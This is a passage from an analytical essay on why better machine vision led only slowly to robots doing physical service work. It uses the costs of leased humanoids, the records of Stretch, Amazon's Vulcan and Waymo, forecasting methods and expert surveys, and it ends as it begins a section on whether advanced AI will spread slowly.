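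Small sites make it hard to reach these numbers. A hotel cleans most of its rooms between check-out and check-in. If that gives a robot five hours of work a day, the robot in the worked example would cost about $46 an hour even if it worked as fast as a person.

Employers also can't always cut staff in proportion to the work a robot takes over. If a robot does two hours of shelf-filling for the only clerk on duty at night, the shop still needs someone at the till. Its wage bill stays the same, so it gains only if the clerk has other useful work to do. A warehouse with 50 people doing the same task can use robots to cut that number to 45, which is one reason humanoid makers are selling to warehouses first.

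### What leasing changes

A small employer may not have $220,000 to spend on a machine that could be out of date in three years. Many makers therefore lease robots for a regular fee that includes software and repairs, an arrangement called robots-as-a-service. Agility charges about $8,500 a month for a Digit, plus $25,000 for deployment.

Over a robot's full five-year life, leasing costs $535,000 and buying costs $400,000. Over three years the two cost almost the same ($331,000 and $328,000), and a customer who leased can then return the robot. That option is useful because the robot may become obsolete. Agility wrote off $2.8 million of equipment in 2025, and Sankar suspects that this was earlier robots going out of use before their five years were up.

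A monthly lease doesn't solve the problem of short working hours, because the customer pays $8,500 whether the robot works one shift or three. Sankar calculates that a Digit matches the cost of warehouse labour at about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts, and expects customers who use it less not to renew. An hourly fee would shift that risk to the maker, which would probably charge more per hour or require a minimum number of hours to recover the robot's cost. Small shops would gain most if several could share one robot overnight, but someone would have to move it between them.

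Leasing also means the maker has to pay for the robots up front. Sankar puts the parts for one Digit at about $150,000, so 1,000 robots need about $150 million of parts before most of the rent comes in. Agility spent about $100 million more than it took in during 2025, and its stock market listing raised about $465 million before expenses, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The company plans to have about 7,000 robots at work in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. If each of those 25,000 replaced two people, together they would replace less than 2 percent of today's US stockers and order fillers.

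Prices could fall a long way if Agility cuts the cost of parts to $30,000, as it hopes to do once it builds 10,000 robots a year. Including Agility's own figures for delivery and servicing, each Digit would then cost the company about $24,000 a year over five years, or less than $12 an hour on a single shift. If Agility leased it out at cost and it worked at half human speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $23 before supervision, slightly less than a stocker costs now. Agility would have to charge more to make a profit, but the estimate shows that robots could eventually compete with workers at sites that run one shift.

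GXO is the most experienced customer for such leases. It tried Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year lease in June 2024. In November 2026 it signed a second agreement with another humanoid maker, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years, also as a service (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)).

The figure of 1,000 is a maximum. Trials begin in 2027 and cover picking, moving cases and totes, packing and sorting. Each use must meet agreed productivity and safety targets. If those targets are met, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027. GXO has worked with Apptronik since 2024 and has had leased humanoids in one of its warehouses for more than two years, but it still wants to measure how much work the robots do before committing to a fleet.

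## Where did better vision bring automation?

Humanoid robots are new to warehouses. Other robots that depend on machine vision already unload trailers, fill storage shelves and drive taxis for paying customers. If handling, reliability, integration and cost hold robots back, these machines should have had less trouble with each of them.

### Epoch AI's ratings

In 2026 Epoch AI rated how well robots perform 14 tasks. It judged the best robot of any shape for each task, excluding machines that only repeat a programmed movement or that a person steers.

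| Level | What it means | Handling tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots can do only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | None |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have single skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | None |
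| Validated in the lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled places | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, but in few places or for few purposes | None | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items | Inspecting seabeds, cables and pipes |

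All three navigation tasks have left the laboratory, but only one of the 11 handling tasks has. The ratings are judgements and may slightly overstate progress in navigation. For example, Epoch AI put carrying a person through a building at the pilot stage because separate robots already do the parts in airports and hospitals, although no single robot had done the whole task.

Automation of cleaning tasks is further along in one respect than their ratings suggest. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. People had to take over remotely in many unusual situations, and the robot took about ten times as long as a person to take out the rubbish. Dyna Robotics, whose napkin-folding robot ran for 24 hours without help, has also put a robot to work at a commercial laundry. It folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients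 in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. Soft items are usually harder to handle, but these towels were all much alike and arrived at one table. A hotel that sends its linen out could therefore benefit from robots without using any in its bedrooms.

### Unloading trailers

Stretch, a wheeled robot arm from Boston Dynamics, is the best evidence for Brain's view that machine vision would let robots do physical work. Boxes in a trailer vary in size and shift on the road, so an arm that repeated a fixed path would not work. Stretch finds each box with cameras, grips it with suction cups and puts it on a conveyor belt. According to Boston Dynamics' *Automate Trailer and Container Unloading*, Stretch does not need to be programmed with box sizes or types beforehand, and it picks up boxes that fall.

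By December 2026, Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes and were unloading about 800,000 a week for companies including DHL, Gap and Maersk (Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026)).

In Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics*, Tim Tetzlaff of DHL Supply Chain described the work that people still do. Staff use an iPad to move the robot from its charger to the dock door. When a box has burst open or lost its tape, the system calls someone to deal with it. A light fence keeps people away from the arm. Staff also unload whatever the robot can't, such as a container full of canoes or ironing boards.

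Tetzlaff put Stretch's speed at 700 boxes an hour, and said a person might beat that for the first hour but couldn't keep it up. At that speed, unloading 800,000 boxes a week takes about 1,140 hours, which is the work of 29 people if they match the robot's speed. If people average only half its speed over a shift, the whole fleet replaces fewer than 60 workers. Boston Dynamics estimates that companies ship about 200 billion boxes a year worldwide, so Stretch unloads about one in 5,000.

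Getting even that far took years. DHL and Boston Dynamics began working together in 2018, and the first prototype ran in 2019, according to Boston Dynamics' *Warehouse Robotics*. *Watch Boston Dynamics' Stretch unload a DHL trailer* (Wessling, 2023) reported that DHL signed a $15 million deal in January 2022 and had robots at work a year later. Early tests used perfect shoe boxes, so DHL shipped the engineers wet and dented ones, which helped them design the gripper. In June 2025 DHL had ten of the robots in three countries, and it plans to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

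Vision doesn't seem to limit Stretch now. *Boston Dynamics focuses Stretch Gen 2 on dock uptime* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company designed the second generation to address physical wear and slow repairs, the faults that had stopped early robots in use. When an arm jams deep inside a container, someone may have to squeeze past it to reset it, holding up the whole dock.

### Amazon's shelves

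Amazon's most successful warehouse robots hardly need vision and don't handle products. In the system Amazon got by buying the robot maker Kiva, a low robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a person, who stands still and picks out the item. The robots steer by markers on the floor. Epoch AI says Amazon has deployed more than a million robots, most of them with limited autonomy, and BTW Media warns that this doesn't mean a million machines can fill orders by themselves.

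The system saves people the walking, but they still do the handling. A shop can't easily copy this because its shelves have to stay where customers can find them.

People still had to put new stock on Amazon's movable shelves more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes Vulcan, the Amazon robot that now does a little of this work. Of the robots that have succeeded, Vulcan comes closest to stocking a shop. The shelves consist of small fabric bins, already crowded with unrelated products, with elastic bands across the front to stop things falling out.

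The robot fills a bin in five steps:

1. A person takes items out of a crate, checks them for damage, removes any the robot can't handle (such as liquids) and places them on a conveyor.
2. The items wait in a rack with 32 slots. Cameras photograph the bins, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each.
3. The software chooses an item, a bin and a way of inserting it, weighing the chance of success against the time it would take.
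4. One machine pulls the elastic bands aside. If necessary, the main arm uses a thin metal plank to push the bin's contents together, and force sensors measure how hard it is pushing.
5. Small conveyor belts inside the gripper feed the item into the gap. If it doesn't fit, the robot takes it back and returns it to the rack.

In 100,000 attempts, the robot stowed the item correctly 85.9 percent of the time. In another 9.3 percent, it failed but kept hold of the item for another try. The other 4.8 percent were defects, mostly dropped items, and 0.24 percent of attempts damaged something. Simple insertions succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when the robot had to push things aside first.

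Touch improved the robot's estimates of free space. Estimates from cameras alone were too low by an average of 36 millimetres. After the robot had pushed against the contents, the average error almost disappeared, though individual estimates were still often off by 30 millimetres or more.

Amazon's 2025 results suggest that Epoch AI's top rating for picking and placing is too high for Vulcan, though those results may have improved since. Epoch AI's definition of the task requires more than 99 percent reliability, and its evidence for that figure came from interviews with roboticists.

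Vulcan succeeds commercially with these numbers partly because it can choose which item to stow and where. With 32 items waiting and up to 52 bins in front of it, it has as many as 1,664 pairings to pick from, whereas a shop robot holding a can of soup has one right place to put it. Dropped items are also less trouble in a warehouse. A supermarket robot that dropped items as often as Vulcan would leave about 38 on the floor for every 1,000 it tried to shelve.

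In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. One person can feed three robots, so each person at the conveyor accounts for about 670 items an hour, nearly three times the manual rate. That figure leaves out the people who pick up dropped items and repair the machines.

Amazon says its Vulcan robot can handle about 75 percent of the types of item the company stores and asks a person to take over when it can't move something. It mostly fills the top rows, which people need a ladder to reach, and the bottom rows. It works in what Epoch AI calls a "humanless zone", while people do the same job elsewhere on the floor. Vulcan has spread slowly. More than a year after the paper, TechRepublic's *Amazon's 'Proteus' Robot Heads to Europe in $11B Automation Push* still named only two sites, in Spokane and Hamburg.

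### Driverless taxis

Brain's argument should work best for driving. Computers have long been able to steer and brake, and a car touches nothing but the road. Nearly all the difficulty is in working out what is around the car and what those things will do next.

Driving still took a long time to automate. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo started charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with an employee still behind the wheel. It opened a fully driverless service to the public there in 2020, 15 years after the race and eight years after neural networks became the dominant method of image recognition.

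Waymo's service grew fast once it worked. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, in eWeek, reported 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and noted that the same rate of growth would bring a million a week by early 2026. Waymo did not reach a million by then, and Fortune put the figure at more than half a million in November 2026. Waymo said its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week early in 2026. People drive very roughly 55 billion miles a year in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so Waymo's share would be under half of one percent even if it did all its driving there.

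Waymo's safety analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in five urban areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 the company estimates for human drivers on similar streets. Over the same distance, the figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. It examined about 50 million earlier miles and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers had, though Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers (Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026)).

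The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has had trouble. On 11 November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The state had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May. After the November order, Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas and that it kept its city service running.

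Reports of these incidents don't establish whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and responded wrongly. In either case, a car has fewer safe options on a freeway than on a city street, where it can usually slow down and stop. Doing that at freeway speed may cause a crash.

Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and Quartz (2026) reported that they drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Remote staff can give guidance when a car's software can't determine how to proceed. Driverless taxis therefore show that good perception is valuable, but not that better image recognition was enough to automate driving.

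### What the successes have in common

Four conditions come up repeatedly in these cases, though no case meets all of them perfectly.

Epoch AI also concludes from its 14 tasks that autonomy works where the environment is controlled or forgiving. A robot unloading a trailer handles mostly boxes and has one place to put them. A robotaxi can be a few centimetres off its line without anyone noticing.

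Better vision brought automation where a robot could work for most of the day. Stretch can work for 16 hours at a time, and Amazon designed Vulcan to run for more than 20 hours a day. Epoch AI argues that speed is not the main obstacle to deployment, because a robot three to ten times slower than a person can make up for it by working longer. In 20 hours, a robot at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, but in a hotel's five-hour cleaning window it does less than two.

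**A fallback when the robot is stuck.** DHL's staff deal with burst boxes, and Vulcan puts an item back and tries another.

Better vision brought automation to sites that their owners could redesign. Amazon says it built one of its newer warehouses around a robotic storage system that holds more than 30 million items. The company can put markers on the floor and fence off an aisle without anyone else's permission.

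| Condition | Stocking shops | Cleaning hotel rooms | Painting buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured or forgiving | Partly: known products and fixed places, but tight gaps and untidy shelves | Poor: every guest leaves a different mess | Good on large new walls, poor in a furnished home |
| High use per machine | Good overnight in a big supermarket, poor in a small shop | Poor: about five hours a day | Poor: robots wait for other trades |
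| Fallback | Good if staff are on duty at night | Fair: a housekeeper is near, but perhaps on another floor | Good: a supervisor is already there |
| Owner can redesign | Partly: the chain owns the shelves, but customers have to use them | Good in a new hotel, poor in an old one | Good for a public housing agency, poor for a householder |

The four conditions fit the record fairly well. Painting robots have spread furthest in Singapore's new public housing, and the most common cleaning robots are floor scrubbers, which meet all four conditions in a large shop. Robots do the least in hotel rooms, where no kind of site does well on every condition.

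The conditions were drawn from the same successes they are supposed to explain, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Cases that break the pattern are more informative. Walmart's shelf-scanning robots had an easy task, plenty of shelves to check, staff nearby and an owner who could change the shops, but Walmart dropped them because the information wasn't worth enough. The conditions make a robot workable, but the work also has to be worth automating. In Japan, hundreds of convenience stores use fridge-filling robots even though each robot has little work to do.

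Redesigning the site is the least necessary of the four. Waymo doesn't own the streets, and Stretch needs little more than a conveyor and a light fence. The owners of Waymo, Stretch and Vulcan could all give their machines the easier part of the work and leave the rest to people. Waymo chooses its roads, and DHL can send canoes to a human crew. A supermarket could do the same by giving its robot the cans and its clerks the bags of crisps. A hotel gains much less by dividing up the work in a room, because the housekeeper still has to go into every room to finish it.

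## How should a forecast get from a capability to its use?

Brain identified a real obstacle and correctly predicted that researchers would remove it, but assumed that little else stood in the way. This one-bottleneck reasoning treats the most visible obstacle as the only one.

The mistake is easy to make because one obstacle can hide another. Until robots could find a can of soup, nobody could learn much about how often they would drop it. Once robots could see better, the main problem seems to have become grasping in Amazon's contests, speed in the mock supermarket, and worn parts and slow repairs for Boston Dynamics' Stretch.

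A forecaster can sometimes check for obstacles beyond the first by testing a robot under remote control. Such a robot has, in effect, a person's eyesight and judgement, so if robots lacked only vision, it should work about as well as a person. In the mock supermarket, the remote-controlled robot was only somewhat faster than the robot working alone, and still several times slower than a clerk. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the operator sees through cameras and can't feel what the robot touches. Engineers had remote-controlled arms long before 2003, so someone could have tested Brain's claim when he made it.

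### The weakest task

The economist Michael Kremer put a similar idea into mathematical form in 1993. He named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a simple version, the value of a product is the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together:

y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q measures how well someone does a task, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), but the arithmetic is the same as for a robot that must get every step right. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

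Suppose a robot's vision scores 0.5 and its handling 0.2, so y is 0.1. Perfect vision raises y only to 0.2. A forecaster who looks only at vision in effect sets handling to 1, and so expects y to reach 1 too. Better vision also makes improvements in handling more valuable. Raising handling from 0.2 to 0.4 would have added 0.1 to y before the improvement in vision, and adds 0.2 after it. This may be part of the reason companies now spend so much on handling data.

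Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford use a related formula for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks "weak links" when extra output of one can't make up for a shortage of another:

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task. The number σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and it is below 1 for weak links. If every task but one became unlimited, total output would equal the amount of the remaining task.

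When σ = ½, 1/Y is the sum of the 1/Yᵢ, just as the times for the parts of a job add up. A cleaner who spends 30 minutes on a hotel room, divided equally among five tasks, cleans two rooms an hour. If a machine made one task instant, she would clean 2.5 rooms an hour. A second instant task would bring her to 3.3, a third to 5 and a fourth to 10. Most of the gain comes at the end, so good progress on the first task is little help in predicting when the large gains will arrive.

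Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if US businesses had used machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, even if the machines had improved just as much. The estimate is preliminary and rough, partly because they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses automated each year, but it suggests that spreading machines to new tasks contributed much more than improving them at old ones. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert.

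The result depends heavily on σ. When businesses can easily replace a scarce task with something else, σ is higher and the weak links matter less. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

### Brain's forecast as a chain of conditions

A forecaster can avoid one-bottleneck reasoning by listing every condition that must hold before a technology is widely used and giving each one a probability. For example, a forecaster in 2015 might have asked how likely robots were to do most of the shelf-stocking in US supermarkets by 2030. The numbers below only illustrate the method. Each probability assumes that all the conditions above it hold.

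| Condition, in time for 2030 | Probability | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| Vision: robots recognise nearly all products and find their places | 95% | 95% |
| Manipulation: they can pick up and place most products | 50% | 48% |
| Reliability: failures are rare enough for the staff on duty to handle | 60% | 29% |
| Integration: chains can fit robots to ordinary shops | 70% | 20% |
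| Cost: the robot's work costs less than a clerk's | 50% | 10% |
| Adoption: most chains buy enough robots by the deadline | 60% | 6% |

The forecaster is almost sure about vision and thinks every other condition is at least as likely as not, but the final probability is only 6 percent. Brain in effect put 100 percent in each of the last five rows. Even 90 percent in each would give a final probability of 56 percent.

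The table also shows that manipulation deserves the most research. If the forecaster became certain that the vision condition would be met, the result would rise only from 6.0 to 6.3 percent. The same certainty about manipulation would double it to 12 percent. In 2015, most of the LessWrong debate was about vision scores, though vision was the condition that mattered least to the result.

Past cases are a better guide to the later conditions than intuition. Simbe's shelf scanner took six years to reach every store of one chain, while Singapore's painting robots spread in less than three with the government's help. A forecaster who expects chains to take about five years to adopt a robot therefore has to ask whether the other conditions will hold by 2025, since a robot that meets them in 2029 would be too late for a 2030 forecast.

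### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying probabilities this way can easily make a forecaster too pessimistic, most often because they treat related conditions as independent. Suppose that manipulation and reliability both depend on whether robots keep improving with more data, which is as likely as not. If robots do keep improving, each condition has a 90 percent chance of being met, and if they don't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each condition then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying gives 25 percent. The correct probability that both are met is 41 percent (half of 0.9 × 0.9, plus half of 0.1 × 0.1). Cost is also tied to reliability, because a robot that needs less help is cheaper to supervise.

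The result also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the problem. Someone who splits reliability into four conditions and gives each 60 percent cuts that row from 60 to 13 percent without learning anything about robots. The remedy is to raise the later probabilities to reflect the earlier successes. A robot that handles most products and rarely drops them is quite likely to notice a drop too.

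Engineers can also work around a condition, as Amazon did with its shelf-carrying robots and Waymo with its remote staff. If each of the last five conditions in the table has a 30 percent chance of a workaround when the direct route fails, the final probability rises from 6 to 16 percent. But a workaround often changes the outcome. Amazon's robots left the picking to people, so a forecast about workers' jobs would still have been wrong.

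Two recent economic models give other reasons why tasks aren't automated one at a time. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb note that when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and can do them better. Automating one task therefore changes how much an employer gains by automating the next, and the most profitable choice may be to automate several at once or none. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies AI doing consecutive steps. Handing work back and forth between people and AI is costly, so a firm may give AI a middle step that a person would do better. Both models suggest that use can stay low for a long time and then jump, which a list of separate task probabilities does not show.

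### What AI researchers predicted

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, led three large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and her colleagues asked when AI would be able to reach each milestone, then used the combined answers to estimate the year by which AI had a 50% chance of reaching it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which had 352 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778.

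| Milestone | Survey | Even odds by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Not shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | 2016 | About 2025 | Probably not reached |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not reached |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | About 2050 | Reached |
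| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Reached in 2026 |

The researchers' forecasts were too early for laundry and far too late for mathematics. In 2023 they thought a robot would wire a house ten years before a computer solved a famous mathematical problem. They made the mistake Moravec's paradox describes, underestimating how hard physical work is for machines compared with abstract reasoning.

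Laundry folding is the best-documented of the physical tasks. The 2016 survey respondents expected it to be feasible in 5.6 years, so that forecast is now almost five years overdue. Robots fold towels for paying customers, and Epoch AI rates laundry folding as proven in the laboratory, but there is no evidence yet that a robot can match a shop employee in both speed and quality across ordinary clothes. The milestone could be closer than it looks, because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try.

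In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the first two surveys with events up to 2023. He reports that between 2016 and 2022 the researchers pushed the laundry date back five and a half years, from 2021.5 to 2027. He suspects that many respondents name a length of time that sounds right for a task of that difficulty instead of working out a date. That would explain why the second group of researchers predicted that nine milestones would come later than they did, including some that had already happened when they answered.

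Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right" overall, with six milestones too early and six too late. But his dates don't always match the published ones. He credits the researchers with predicting the exact year AI would write good school essays, 2023, while Grace and colleagues gave 2026.

Forecasts about software have more often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that experts and people with strong forecasting records had underestimated AI's progress on three tests covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue, so in that case paid use exceeded the forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*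 found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later, so accuracy over one year doesn't show whose long-run forecasts are right.

### Every task, but not every job

In all three surveys, some researchers also estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", while others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two groups gave very different dates, although the questions sound like they describe the same event.

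| Survey | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every job | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A job consists mostly of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do nearly every job. The later surveys told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so slow adoption should not explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Grace and colleagues listed this among the possible explanations in 2024, along with the possibility that people picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. In the journal version of the paper, published in 2025 under the same title, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues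 say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

Physical work can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts for all tasks and for all jobs. In 2023, before giving a date for all jobs, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They most often chose occupations in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. In 2016, estimates of the time needed to automate an AI researcher's work ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. A machine able to do every task by 2061 could also do AI research by then, so the two sets of answers contradict each other.

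The order of the questions is a more likely cause. People who gave a date for all jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Picturing a particular job brings its difficult parts to mind, much as listing conditions does, and this moves the date later. Wording alone can also have a large effect. In 2023, respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task gave answers that implied 17 years, while those who gave the probability for set years gave answers that implied 34.

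The survey can't show which of the two dates is better. Concrete questions remind people of real obstacles, but may also lead them to overlook progress that would remove several obstacles at once. A forecaster can reasonably ask the question both ways and treat the gap between the answers as a measure of how weakly supported they are.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he wrote that the predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* updated the list in the middle of the year.

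| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's score in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use that help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, scored early |
| Robots in use that carry a package from the vehicle into the house | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, scored early |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, scored early |
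| Driverless taxis in one major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | No earlier than 2032 | Open |
| Skilled robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| An expensive robot on sale that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2030 | Open, and he doubts it will come that soon |

Brooks's predictions about physical work have been much better than Brain's. He expected research, engineering and sales each to take years, and the robots he said would not be here yet have not arrived. But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens early, so a person who gives 2028 for a machine that arrives in 2060 is still counted as right. Brooks has done worse when he also named a latest date. For example, he expected more than one tourist flight a week to the edge of space by 2026, and regular flights haven't started.

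Brooks was too cautious about driverless taxis. Waymo carries passengers between places they choose in several cities, at least six years before the date he gave. He leaves the prediction open because the cars still need remote staff and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. He also reports that a Waymo once dropped him somewhere other than his house, after he had spent more than 20 minutes talking to customer support.

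That is a fair description of what the technology still can't do, but it is a weak reason not to count the service. Brooks accepts remote help when he scores the prediction about 50 cities, and by the same standard his 2032 date was wrong. People who want a lift don't need a car that never uses remote help, so the company could offer the service without meeting the reliability condition.

Brooks was also surprised by the growth in Falcon 9 launches, which he had not predicted. SpaceX launched the rocket 46 times in the rocket's first eight years and had reached 582 launches by the start of 2026, which he calculates as growth of 38 percent a year for eight years. Even complicated hardware can spread quickly once it works, particularly when the maker is also a big customer, as SpaceX was for about half the launches.

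### How factories adopted electric motors

Economists often cite electricity as the main example of slow adoption, mainly because of *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

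David attributes the delay to factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity at first kept the shafts and replaced only the engine, which saved some fuel. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But that usually meant building a new factory, so owners whose old factories still worked had good reason to wait. David linked the eventual change to about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

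The parallel with robots is closest for integration. Putting a robot into an old hotel is like attaching a motor to a factory's old shafts, while Amazon's warehouses and the planned robot hotel in Shenzhen are more like the new factories. If the comparison holds, the pace will depend partly on how often owners rebuild. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says that technologies such as household electricity and container shipping needed more than 50 years of large-scale deployment to reshape the economy.

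A forecast shouldn't copy the dates of electrification, which is only one case, and one people remember because it was slow. Factory owners in 1900 also had to wait for power stations and cables, while a shop that wants a floor scrubber already has electricity. Most importantly, by 1899 an owner could buy an electric motor that worked all day, and then had to reorganise the factory around it. A hotel can't yet buy a robot that cleans a bathroom reliably. David's 40 years are therefore a guide only to the last conditions in the chain, and for cleaning hotel rooms that period has hardly begun.

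## Will advanced AI spread as slowly?

Machine vision improved quickly and changed physical service jobs slowly. It is tempting to expect the same of advanced AI, meaning systems that can do much or all of the mental work people do. The argument by analogy has four premises:

1. Researchers taught machines to see, but people kept the jobs because robots also had to handle things, work reliably, fit the site and cost less than a worker.
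2. Advanced AI will also need much more than its own abilities before it changes most work.
3. Meeting those other needs will take years or decades, because they depend on people, organisations and equipment.
4. AI will do little to speed this up.

The record supports the first premise. But much of the delay occurred because machines still lacked capabilities they needed, so the record is weaker evidence of how long employers take to adopt a machine that works. The dispute about advanced AI is over the other three premises.

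### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean minor. They separate four stages: invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use them), adoption (a person or firm decides to use a product) and diffusion (use spreads, and organisations, habits and laws change to suit it). Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods does not cause sudden diffusion. They expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

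Some of their evidence closely resembles what happened with the robots. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' diagnoses. Safety requirements can also slow learning. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement over two decades because each expansion of practice had to be safe.

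Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that headline figures exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on a given day. These figures are old for a fast-moving field, and they describe typical users rather than the heaviest ones.

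The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputing that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in capabilities shouldn't change anyone's mind about their thesis, because the limits they describe lie outside the AI. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

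### What the labour market showed in 2026

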